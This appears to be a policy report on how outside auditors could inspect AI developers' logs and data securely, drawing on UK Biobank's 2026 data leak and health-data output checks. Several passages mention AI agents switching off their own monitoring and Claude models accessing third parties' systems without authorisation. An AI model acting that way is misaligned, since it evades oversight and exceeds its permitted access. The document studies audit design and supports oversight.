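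Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the company samples conversations at random and reveals the sampling period only after a study. Random sampling makes the attack much harder. If a study used one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design in advance. That risk is a good reason for an auditor to keep the sampling plan secret and not to treat several imperfect protections as a guarantee.

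A 2025 study of ChatGPT use by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard also kept researchers away from the text. The study covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. After personal identifiers were removed, AI classifiers labelled messages by topic and purpose, and the researchers saw only the labels. To study users' jobs and demographics, the team used a data clean room, according to Harvard's D3 research institute. An outside vendor held the data and ran only queries approved in advance. The vendor returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

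Nobody could browse the records in the study's clean room, whereas people read confidential documents in the clean rooms that companies use in mergers. The vendor, rather than OpenAI, was the custodian of part of the data. An audit could use the same arrangement to produce counts if someone other than the developer approved the queries.

### What output checkers look for

Most output checks start with a minimum count. Genomics England masks counts below 5, and OpenSAFELY removes counts of 7 or fewer. In Northern Ireland, the Honest Broker Service's *HBS Researcher Output Checking Guidelines* (2026) set the minimum at 10. All of Us' *Data and Statistics Dissemination Policy* forbids researchers from publishing any count from 1 to 20, or figures that would let a reader work one out.

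Readers can sometimes recover a small count by subtracting one table from another. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* gives an example with two tables, one for everybody and one for men.

| People aged 21–30 | Number in the group | Number with heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 20 | 8 |
| Men | 19 | 7 |
| Women, by subtraction | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one table counts the people in a group and how many of them have heart disease, and a second table gives the same counts for the men only. If subtracting the second from the first leaves one woman with heart disease, anyone who knows that woman learns that she has it. To prevent this, OpenSAFELY asks researchers to remove small counts and round the rest to the nearest 5. The first table would then show 20 people, 10 of them with heart disease, and the second would show 20 men, with the heart disease count left blank. Subtracting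 one from the other would no longer reveal that the group includes a woman.

The limit for removing small counts has to take rounding into account. OpenSAFELY used to remove only counts of 5 or fewer, so a rounded count of 5 had to be either 6 or 7. With the higher limit, the lowest published count is 10, which could be anything from 8 to 12. Rounding also helps when researchers repeat a study, because a rise from 31 to 32 patients would otherwise show that one person had joined.

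A checker must also look for revealing results that a minimum count would miss. If a table shows that all 40 teenagers in a group tested positive for a drug, it reveals each teenager's result. *'Safe Outputs' and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023), from the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group that runs the platform, contrasts fixed rules with principles-based checks. Fixed rules are consistent and need little training to apply, but they can block harmless results. Principles-based checks let a researcher argue that an unusual result is safe, but they require a checker who can judge the argument.

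OpenSAFELY's researchers check their own results and explain what each file shows before two checkers review it. About 30% of rejections are for unrounded counts, 25% for too little explanation and 20% for small counts that the researcher should have removed, according to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*. Most of these rejections seem to result from ordinary mistakes.

Checking outputs is fairly quick. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. Checkers answered 91% of them within seven days, and about 95% of the reviews they timed took less than half an hour. If two checkers each spent 15 minutes on every request, all 447 would have taken about 220 hours. Other services are slower, and researchers in Northern Ireland may wait up to 20 working days for final results. UK Biobank's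 *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026), an invitation to bid for a £2 million automated system, describes manual checking as costly, fallible and unable to keep up with the 5,000 papers a year that use UK Biobank data.

Outputs from an AI audit would be harder to check. The evidence for a finding might be a long transcript of an agent at work, and checkers can't round text as they can numbers. An auditor might also train a classifier on private logs and want to use it at another developer. medConfidential objects to releasing large models trained on patient records because they may contain patient data that no one can find by inspection, and the classifier would raise the same concern. The auditor could leave the classifier in the enclave and take out only its results and a description of how it works.

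### Differential privacy

Minimum counts and rounding work only if someone has anticipated how an outsider might combine the results. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever else the outsider knows. A procedure for publishing results is differentially private if every possible result is almost equally likely whether or not the dataset includes any one person's data. The EDPB suggests a less formal version of this comparison to test whether an inference about someone depends on their own data.

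In symbols, a procedure M satisfies the definition if, for any two such datasets D and D′ and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect people more. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

A data holder can meet this standard by adding random noise to a count before publishing it, usually Laplace noise, which is most likely to be close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. Its scale is the largest change one person can make to the count, divided by ε. If each person can add at most 1 and ε is 0.1, the scale is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, and the standard deviation is 10 × √2, or about 14.

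| True count | Range of the published count, 95% of the time | Chance that the published count is 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 970 to 1,030 | Almost 100% |
| 3 | −27 to 33 | 50% |
| 0 | −30 to 30 | 37% |

The noise hardly affects a count of 1,000, but it makes a count of 3 almost impossible to distinguish from zero. Each table also has its own noise, so subtracting one table from another doesn't reveal the exact difference.

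Repeated questions weaken the privacy guarantee. Ten counts with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of up to 1, so the data holder has to set a total budget. An auditor who asks many follow-up questions could use it up before finishing the audit. Hiding heavy chatbot users also requires more noise. If one user could account for 100 of the conversations in a count, the noise would need a scale of 1,000 at the same ε, which would obscure even a count of 1,000. Counting users instead of conversations avoids this, but it does not show how often something happened.

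Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees of this kind are hard to apply to Clio's written descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues mention a similar system, URANIA, that provides them, and doubt that Anthropic's other protections will be enough without a formal guarantee.

### The rare events that auditors want

Suppose a developer's agents switched off their own monitoring in 3 of 10 million sessions. A safety auditor would want to know about all three. OpenSAFELY's rules would remove the count, Clio would drop the cluster, and differential privacy would add enough noise to hide the number. Researchers can also avoid small counts by merging categories, but this might put the three cases in a group of 400 "technical errors". After its privacy audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster, which should protect users better but will hide more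 of the rare behaviour.

If a data holder publishes zeros but removes counts from 1 to 7, an auditor can infer from a blank that the event happened at least once. That may justify a closer look, but the auditor cannot learn from the blank what the agents did or why.

Minimum counts protect people, but many of the events that concern auditors are things a model did. If agents misbehaved in an internal test with invented users, releasing the exact count exposes no member of the public. Even a count from real use may be harmless, because few people would know whose agent had switched off its monitoring. Details such as the date, the task and the company involved pose most of the risk.

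Biomedical data holders already make exceptions to their output rules. OpenSAFELY makes them rarely, for results that are important to a study and carry very little risk. All of Us lets researchers ask a board for permission to publish counts below 20. Audits would need such exceptions routinely. The auditor could read the three sessions inside the enclave and write an account without identifying details. A reviewer would then compare the account with the originals before release.

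### Whose secrets the check protects

Output checks in medicine mainly protect patients, though they can also protect organisations. For example, OpenSAFELY's checkers reject results about individual GP practices if the results break a separate policy on what studies may publish. A developer reviewing an auditor's findings has its own secrets and reputation to consider as well as its users' privacy.

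Anthropic's pilot shows how these interests can mix. Its contracts allowed it to review results for accuracy, user privacy, confidential company information, and information that could help people break its rules. The company says that unflattering findings are not a privacy harm, and it gave researchers a brief reason for each redaction. It changed or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed in each study, not counting one set of results that it withdrew from the Oxford group because of a badly worded question. But one team at Anthropic made the final decision on what to share. The redactions included descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards. These descriptions could help others do the same, but an auditor of those safeguards would need to see them.

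An audit could use two separate reviews. First, a privacy reviewer who does not work for the developer would remove details that might identify a user or anyone else. The developer could then ask to remove trade secrets or dangerous information, giving a reason for each passage, and a neutral party would decide. The published report would state how much each review had removed. A developer that wanted to hide how often its model failed an internal test could not cite users' privacy, because the privacy reviewer would already have found that the number identified nobody.

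## Enforcing the rules: contracts, sanctions and the UK Biobank breach of 2026

Before April 2026, UK Biobank had no output check and relied mostly on contracts to stop researchers from removing participants' records. In April, some of the records appeared for sale on a Chinese website.

### What binds a user

Data holders usually make the researcher's institution sign the agreement, because an institution can discipline its staff and has more to lose than a single scientist. UK Biobank's standard contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, is not negotiable. The institution promises to use the data only for the approved project, keep it secure, never sell it or pass it on, and delete it when the project ends, usually after three years. These terms appear in the Oversight Committee's June report on the breach (UK Biobank, 2026).

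Each institution must confirm every year who has access and attest that it is following the agreement, or UK Biobank can suspend its access. Staff compare publications with the approved project and check whether their authors were registered to use the data. The agreement also lets UK Biobank audit whether an institution has deleted its copies. Most of these checks, like NIH's, depend on what researchers choose to disclose.

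NIH's terms for dbGaP are similar. Users must report a breach within 24 hours, and NIH can suspend or end their access. Researchers can also lose credit for their work. In 2009 a team at Yale retracted a paper on the genetics of addiction because the paper reported results from dbGaP data before an embargo ended.

Knowingly or recklessly obtaining or disclosing personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it is an offence under section 170 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, punishable only by a fine. UK Biobank says the ICO's criminal investigators contacted it on 29 April about whether a third party had committed this offence. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* points out that the offence covers only personal data. The enquiry is therefore hard to reconcile with UK Biobank's assurances that de-identified records are safe.

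### How the records could leave

UK Biobank began sharing data in 2012 by letting approved researchers download de-identified records, which was the normal method then. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies. UK Biobank started building a cloud enclave, the Research Analysis Platform, in 2020 and opened it to all researchers in September 2021, mainly because whole genomes were too large to send out. Researchers could analyse the genomes only on the platform, but could still download most other data.

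In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default and, with some exceptions, stopped supplying downloads. By the end of August it had marked its own files on the platform as non-downloadable. Researchers still needed to take their results away, so the platform let them download files they had created. Someone could copy participants' records into a new file, label it as results and download it. The contract and the compulsory training forbade this, but nobody checked files before they were downloaded, and the company that ran the platform looked for unusual downloads only afterwards.

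UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England not to put family doctors' records on the platform until an output check was in place. It estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it decided to commission an automated system and began looking for suppliers in February 2026. Staff costs were a reasonable concern for a charity, but in the meantime other health records had less protection than UK Biobank had accepted was necessary for family doctors' records.

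### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

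| Hospital linked to the listing | What the seller offered or showed | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Records of all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | A postgraduate who was not on the project used a colleague's login |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, and a screenshot of participants' identifiers | None |
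| Tongji Hospital | A table with some health outcomes | A temporary employee who was not on the project used a registered researcher's account |

UK Biobank could trace the data because it gives participants different identifiers in each project. Its staff posed as a buyer to get screenshots from the first seller, and a contractor obtained a sample from the third. In the Beijing case, the screenshot contained identifiers from that project, but when the project's lead researcher obtained a dataset from the seller, UK Biobank traced it to a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. The committee could not explain how the Beijing identifiers had ended up in the listing.

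The explanations in the table come from the hospitals' lead researchers, and the committee acknowledged that UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify them. UK Biobank had obtained the platform's activity logs going back to mid-2024 and begun to review them, but the committee warned that the logs might be incomplete.

The committee later reported that, in two of the three cases, the people who took the data had not been registered to use it. The first official account was wrong on this important point. The minister Ian Murray had told Parliament that the incident was "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation" (Hansard, *Thursday 23rd April 2026*, 2026).

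UK Biobank and the government believe that nobody bought the data before Alibaba removed the listings. But UK Biobank's contractor and the researcher in Beijing both obtained datasets, so others may have too, even though no sales have been confirmed.

UK Biobank banned all four hospitals in the table. Murray told Parliament that the bans on the three hospitals known at the time would be permanent, but the committee said UK Biobank might reconsider the bans on the two hospitals in the unexplained case. Second Xiangya must end all its UK Biobank projects, including those of researchers who were not involved in the sale.

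### Closure and reopening

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April at the government's request and notified 28,582 researchers. The closure stopped analyses already running. Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, at first planned to limit the size of files researchers could export and to monitor exports daily. UK Biobank told researchers to expect access again in early May, but the Oversight Committee decided that the platform should stay closed until an output check was in place.

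The committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank accepted them all:

1. Tell the board about serious incidents within 24 hours. In April it had taken a week.
2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of its systems.
4. Review how researchers get access, and consider tougher sanctions.
5. Set up a security team to look for misuse and exposed data.
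6. Make researchers delete downloaded data, and audit the riskiest cases.
7. Stop participants' records from leaving the platform, with manual checks first and automated ones later.
8. Commission research on how easily someone could re-identify participants.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The reopening plan was less strict than the committee's position. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) announced that researchers would return in phases from September, at first unable to download any results. A manual output check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. UK Biobank set three conditions in *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*: outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each project and institution had to be up to date with its training, reports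 and deletions.

The plan fell behind schedule. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had found that the platform met the requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). On 26 November the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a December briefing on the "staged reopening", but did not say when they would regain access.

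By then the platform had been closed for seven months. Researchers had complained of missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and milestones for funded projects. UK Biobank promised to extend every project by six months and not to charge for data storage during the closure. But it stopped accepting applications for new projects. According to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026), it did not expect to add new data until the first half of 2027. The closure could delay thousands of papers.

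The closure cut off scientists who had moved to the safer system. About 1,200 projects still held downloaded data in April 2026, and their researchers could presumably keep working. medConfidential argues that UK Biobank has given researchers terrible incentives.

### Data on public code sites

UK Biobank had been losing control of downloaded data for years before the Xianyu listings. Journals often ask scientists to publish the code behind a paper, and some accidentally posted participants' data with their code on GitHub and similar websites. Collins (2026) told participants in March that UK Biobank had found the first case in 2022. Rocher and Morley say in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that UK Biobank has had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for over 400,000 people.

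medConfidential puts the number of postings above 500 and says that much of the data is still online. It objects that the Oversight Committee's terms of reference covered only the Xianyu incident. The committee interviewed seven executives and two participants in a single day, with UK Biobank's own general counsel as its secretary. It did not examine Yale University, although Murray had told Parliament about Yale's suspension to show that misuse was not confined to China. According to medConfidential (2026), the Yale case came to light because students had posted their work from a 2024 course on GitHub.

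The objection is largely fair. The committee discussed the postings as an example of careless use, and its recommendations on monitoring and deletion would help prevent more of them. But it did not report how many postings there had been or how many participants they exposed, so readers cannot tell from its report whether the sales or the postings did more harm.

Collins answered in March that the data contained no names or addresses, and that UK Biobank had introduced compulsory training, a tool that researchers must use to check code before publishing it, and daily automated searches for exposed data. Collins also wrote that there had been no "hack or data breach". In the reopening plan, however, Collins warned researchers that posting participants' data with their code would be a material breach of contract and bring sanctions.

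The committee's solution is to leave researchers with no copies to post by accident. This will be difficult, since UK Biobank had let about 1,500 institutions download data before the change in 2024. About 700 had not confirmed deleting it even though their agreements had ended, and about 200 others had exemptions that let them keep using copies. Without an audit, a confirmation is only the institution's word, and a researcher may have forgotten a copy on an old laptop or backup drive.

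### What failed and what worked

UK Biobank vetted account holders but could not be sure who was using their accounts. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, makes a stolen password less useful but does not stop a researcher from logging in for a colleague. An unregistered user who got in could take records out because nobody checked the files. One Science Media Centre commentator said the most important change was keeping participants' records on the platform, because the old system had depended on trust.

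UK Biobank also failed to detect the sales itself. It was already paying a company to monitor the internet for its data, but neither that company nor UK Biobank's own searches had flagged the listings. The independent risk expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the anonymous email.

The project-specific identifiers worked well, since even a screenshot was enough to identify a project. The strict block on downloading whole genomes may also have limited the damage. The committee described the exported data as tables, which are far smaller than the genome files.

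By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing, which is fewer than 1 in 2,500. Some participants may have stayed without understanding how much of their data had left the platform.

### Policing AI auditors

An AI audit might involve ten named professionals instead of nearly 30,000 scientists, which would make borrowed logins much easier to prevent. The enclave's operator could meet each auditor, issue a physical security key and require that the most sensitive work be done in a supervised room. Output checks would also cost less. UK Biobank's estimate of 80 checkers is one for roughly every 360 researchers, so even if an auditor's files took 30 times as long to check as a researcher's, one checker could handle a team of ten.

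But a single leak could do a developer more damage. Thousands of scientists already had legitimate access to the records listed on Xianyu, and many buyers could have applied for the same data. A rival developer has no legitimate way to see another company's training data, and learning which training tasks made a model better might save the rival months of expensive experiments.

Some of these secrets are also easy to remember, unlike the medical records of 500,000 people. An auditor could describe a useful training method in conversation, and no output check would prevent it. The leak would also be hard to discover, because a company that received a rival's secrets would keep quiet about them, whereas the sellers on Xianyu had to advertise.

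An adaptation of UK Biobank's identifiers could help trace copied files. A neutral host could add a few invented records to the data, using different ones for each auditor. If one of them turned up elsewhere, the host would know whose copy had leaked. The host would have to leave these records out of any counts, and should not tell the developer which ones they are, because the developer could then leak one itself and blame the auditor.

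### Sanctions and liability

The threat of punishment matters more when a leak is hard to prevent. Some penalties would weigh more heavily on auditors than on scientists.

| Sanction | Scientist using health data | AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the individual | Ends the project, but the scientist can often work with other data | Could end a career if every developer relies on the same accreditation |
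| Ban on the institution | Stops colleagues' projects as well | Could close a firm that does nothing but audits |
| Claim for damages | Harm to participants is hard to price | A developer's losses could exceed the value of the firm |
| Criminal prosecution | A fine, under section 170 in the UK | Up to 10 years in prison for stealing trade secrets under US federal law |

Punishing the whole organisation gives managers a reason to supervise their staff, but it can go too far. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002 after a court convicted it of obstructing justice in the Enron case. Thousands of employees who had never worked for Enron lost their jobs, and the world's five largest accounting firms became four. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. AI has far fewer experienced auditors than accounting, so an accreditor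 might hesitate to withdraw a firm's accreditation even when the firm deserved to lose it. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary bar on handling raw data, would be easier to impose.

Liability for damages raises a similar problem. A firm that earns $500,000 from a basic audit could not pay for a leak that cost a developer $1 billion. If it had to accept unlimited liability, it would probably decline the work or be unable to get insurance, leaving only the largest firms able to audit. For financial audits, German law caps what an auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence at €16 million, but sets no limit for deliberate wrongdoing. A cap for AI auditors could match the insurance they can realistically buy.

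A developer might also try to suppress an embarrassing finding by threatening to sue the auditor for leaking a trade secret. US law already protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. An audit contract should go further and protect any finding that a neutral reviewer has cleared for publication, as well as reports to the regulator about dangerous behaviour that may not break any law.

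### When a developer ends access after a breach

UK Biobank had good reason to reopen because it exists to support research, but a developer in the middle of a difficult audit might be happy to keep access closed. If an auditor broke the rules by emailing a colleague an unredacted page of logs, the developer could suspend the audit while it investigated. If the suspension lasted seven months, as UK Biobank's closure did, the developer might have replaced the model by the time the audit resumed.

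The developer should still be able to act quickly, because a real leak can get worse within hours. A contract could let it suspend access immediately, but access would resume unless an independent body approved the suspension within, say, three days. If one auditor was at fault, the audit firm could replace that person and continue. During the suspension, the neutral host would keep its copies of the data the auditors had already selected.

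Someone other than the developer should also investigate the breach. UK Biobank's review had close ties to UK Biobank's management and relied on hospitals' accounts of their own conduct. A developer investigating its auditor would have an even stronger interest in the result, and might overlook the possibility that one of its own employees was responsible. An independent investigator would need the enclave's complete activity logs, which the host should store where neither the developer nor the auditor can edit them. The final audit report should state how long any suspension lasted and why, and the developer should not be allowed to present an unfinished audit as a pass.

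## What a developer can withhold, and how an auditor could tell

An auditor with secure, uninterrupted access can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer never loaded the relevant records into the enclave. Developers have some legitimate reasons for leaving records out. An auditor who sees only the enclave may not notice that anything is missing.

### Reasons to refuse

An enclave protects data from copying, so it should reassure a developer that fears losing its data, but it will not help one that fears what the auditor will conclude. The second fear comes up in debates over regulation. While Illinois legislators were considering compulsory audits in May 2026, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would make subjective judgements, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The objection has some merit, because experts still disagree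 about what counts as safe practice, but an enclave would not address it. A right of reply might, and Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

Trade secrets are probably the broadest ground for withholding. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces a typical definition, which covers almost any technical or business information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A method of filtering training data clearly fits this definition. A developer might argue that the source of the data does too, even if the source is a pirate library. But companies regularly show trade secrets to suppliers and investors under confidentiality agreements without losing legal protection, so secrecy is a much better reason to control how an auditor reads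 a record than to refuse to show it.

Developers already let some employees and contractors read users' chats, for example to investigate abuse, so a vetted auditor who can't take anything away adds little risk to users' privacy. Deletion is a harder problem, because a developer that deletes chats after 30 days protects its users but also destroys evidence. An auditor who arrives later may not be able to tell whether the developer also meant to hide something.

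Security covers two dangers. The first is that someone might steal a model or its training methods. To prevent this, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) recommend combining secure enclaves, supervised work on site and non-disclosure agreements in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. The second is information that is dangerous for anyone to know, such as a new way to break encryption. AI companies recently made discoveries in cryptography that the US government does not consider an "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor who reads about a dangerous discovery in an enclave will still remember it after leaving, so the developer has to limit how many people read about it.

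Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. A company that shows legal advice to an outsider may lose the right to keep it from opponents in court, even if the outsider read it in a locked room. In the United States, the privilege covers what a client told a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so a lawyer's memo about an incident may be privileged while the logs of the incident are not.

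Companies sometimes try to extend legal privilege to an investigation by hiring the investigators through their lawyers. Capital One, a bank, did this after a data breach in 2019, and a court ordered it to hand over the investigators' report, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. Companies can also use privilege to avoid explaining why data is missing. In the New York copyright cases against it, OpenAI claimed privilege over its reasons for deleting two collections of books that authors say came from a pirate library. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion.

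Third-party licences with data suppliers, such as news publishers or firms that design reinforcement learning tasks, may forbid the developer to show the data to anyone else. An enclave helps if the supplier is worried about copies, but the supplier still has to agree to give auditors access. Developers could avoid this problem in new contracts by including an exception for auditors.

| Ground | Does an enclave answer it? | What an auditor could ask for if the developer still refuses |
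|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Mostly | A neutral reviewer's decision on whether the record is relevant |
| User privacy | Mostly, unless the developer has deleted the record | A copy from which someone independent has removed identifying details |
| Security | Yes for theft, no for dangerous knowledge | Review by one auditor with a security clearance |
| Legal privilege | No | A list of the withheld documents with dates and authors, and the underlying logs |
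| Third-party licences | Only if the supplier agrees | The supplier's name, and the size and dates of the dataset |
| Fear of the conclusion | No | A formal right of reply for the developer |

An auditor can test a refusal by offering to accept stricter terms. Suppose a developer cites trade secrets as its reason for withholding a record. If it still refuses when the auditor offers to read the record on the developer's premises, under supervision and without a phone, copying was probably not its main concern.

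### What current rules require

Developers can withhold far more from the public than from a regulator or auditor, and most current rules cover only what developers publish.

| Rule | Outside check | Main limits on what outsiders see | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | The auditor sees what is "reasonably necessary"; the public and the state get a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
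| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | Redacted safety documents | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | None | Redacted safety documents | $1 million per violation |
| California's AB 2013, since January 2026 | None | A high-level summary of training data | None specified |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand documents and appoint experts | The public sees only a summary of training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
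| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | External evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | The public sees summaries without sensitive details | None of its own |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An external auditor, hired by the end of 2026 | No published terms on access | None |

Illinois is the only state that requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the Act. But legislators did not specify who decides what is necessary.

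The audit covers only the section of the Act that requires a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and make no misleading statements about it. An auditor could ask for the logs of a safety test that the developer promised in its framework, but would struggle to justify a request for the whole training dataset. The audit would probably not cover whether the developer trained on pirated books.

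A developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". These restrictions are a reasonable way to prevent theft, but a strict ban on notes would make omissions harder to find. An auditor who couldn't write down a list of files in March would have trouble noticing in June that one was missing. Auditors of US listed companies must keep their working papers for seven years so that others can check their work. The Illinois legislators seem to have expected AI auditors to have working papers too, because they exempted any such papers that reach state officials from public records requests.

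Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. An official who doubts a redaction may therefore have to rely on the developer's description of it.

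New York and California allow redactions on the same grounds. New York's requirements were tougher in the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, which let state officials see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. That version also required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them, and it banned misleading omissions as well as misleading statements. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains none of these provisions. Developers must now disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's financial regulator will enforce the Act and has broad power to make rules. The regulator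 might therefore restore some of what the legislature removed. Akerman, another law firm, sees no clear mechanism in either state for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

AB 2013, the California law that deals directly with training data, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets. The summary must state the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Developers don't have to list individual documents, and no one is assigned to check the summary against the data. Even so, xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

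The EU's AI Act requires a similar public summary. Under the Commission's template, developers must name large public datasets and the 10% of scraped websites from which they took the most data, but they need to disclose much less about private data. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce demands for documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The larger fine gives developers a stronger reason to search their archives thoroughly. Under the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, developers also promise to give the EU's AI Office unredacted safety reports, except where national security law requires redactions.

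*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord of 29 September 2026 is two pages long. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal) quotes the clause on auditors, which commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The auditor will assess whether the controls work as intended. The clause contains no terms on access to training data or logs.

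On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, published on 6 December, that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that gives its auditor very little to read.

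### The completeness problem

Biomedical researchers have missing data too, but usually for innocent reasons. Participants skip appointments, clinics lose samples and hospitals record the same illness differently. Statisticians have good methods for estimating how much such gaps could distort a result. Since biobanks have little reason to hide records, enclave designers focus on checking what leaves the enclave.

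Financial auditors have long had to deal with companies that leave things out of their records. To check that recorded sales really happened, they pick entries from the ledger and look for the delivery notes. This can't reveal a sale that the company left out of the ledger, so auditors look for missing sales by picking delivery notes and checking for the matching entries.

An AI auditor who searches a log inside an enclave sees only the records the log contains, so the auditor needs evidence from another source to find missing ones. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors could rule out serious deception by a company only at AAL-4, their highest assurance level. Several cheaper methods would make deception harder.

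### Random samples

A developer that selects the sample can leave out awkward records. The auditor should therefore draw the sample at random, after the developer has fixed a numbered list of all its records. The random numbers should come from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery, so that the developer cannot predict which records the auditor will draw.

An auditor needs a large sample to find rare behaviour. If agents switch off their own monitoring in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, the auditor must sample about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Even a large sample cannot include sessions that are missing from the list it is drawn from.

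An auditor can check the list against billing records. Business customers usually pay by the token, so the tokens a developer billed in a month should roughly match the tokens in its logs for those customers. A developer that understated its sales to hide sessions would also be misstating its revenue, which financial auditors already examine. This method does not cover free users or the developer's own staff.

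Incidents that reach other organisations also leave records there. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models accessed third parties' systems without authorisation. An auditor could ask such organisations when the access took place, then look for the same events in the developer's logs.

### Planting known conversations

An auditor can also create the outside evidence. Suppose an auditor uses ordinary accounts to hold 60 conversations with a developer's chatbot over three months, keeps a copy of each, and then looks for them in the logs. If the developer had dropped 5% of its records at random, each conversation would have a 95% chance of still being in the logs, and the chance that all 60 were there would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Finding all 60 would therefore be fairly strong evidence against a random loss of 5% or more.

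| Share of records dropped at random | Chance that all 60 conversations are present | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

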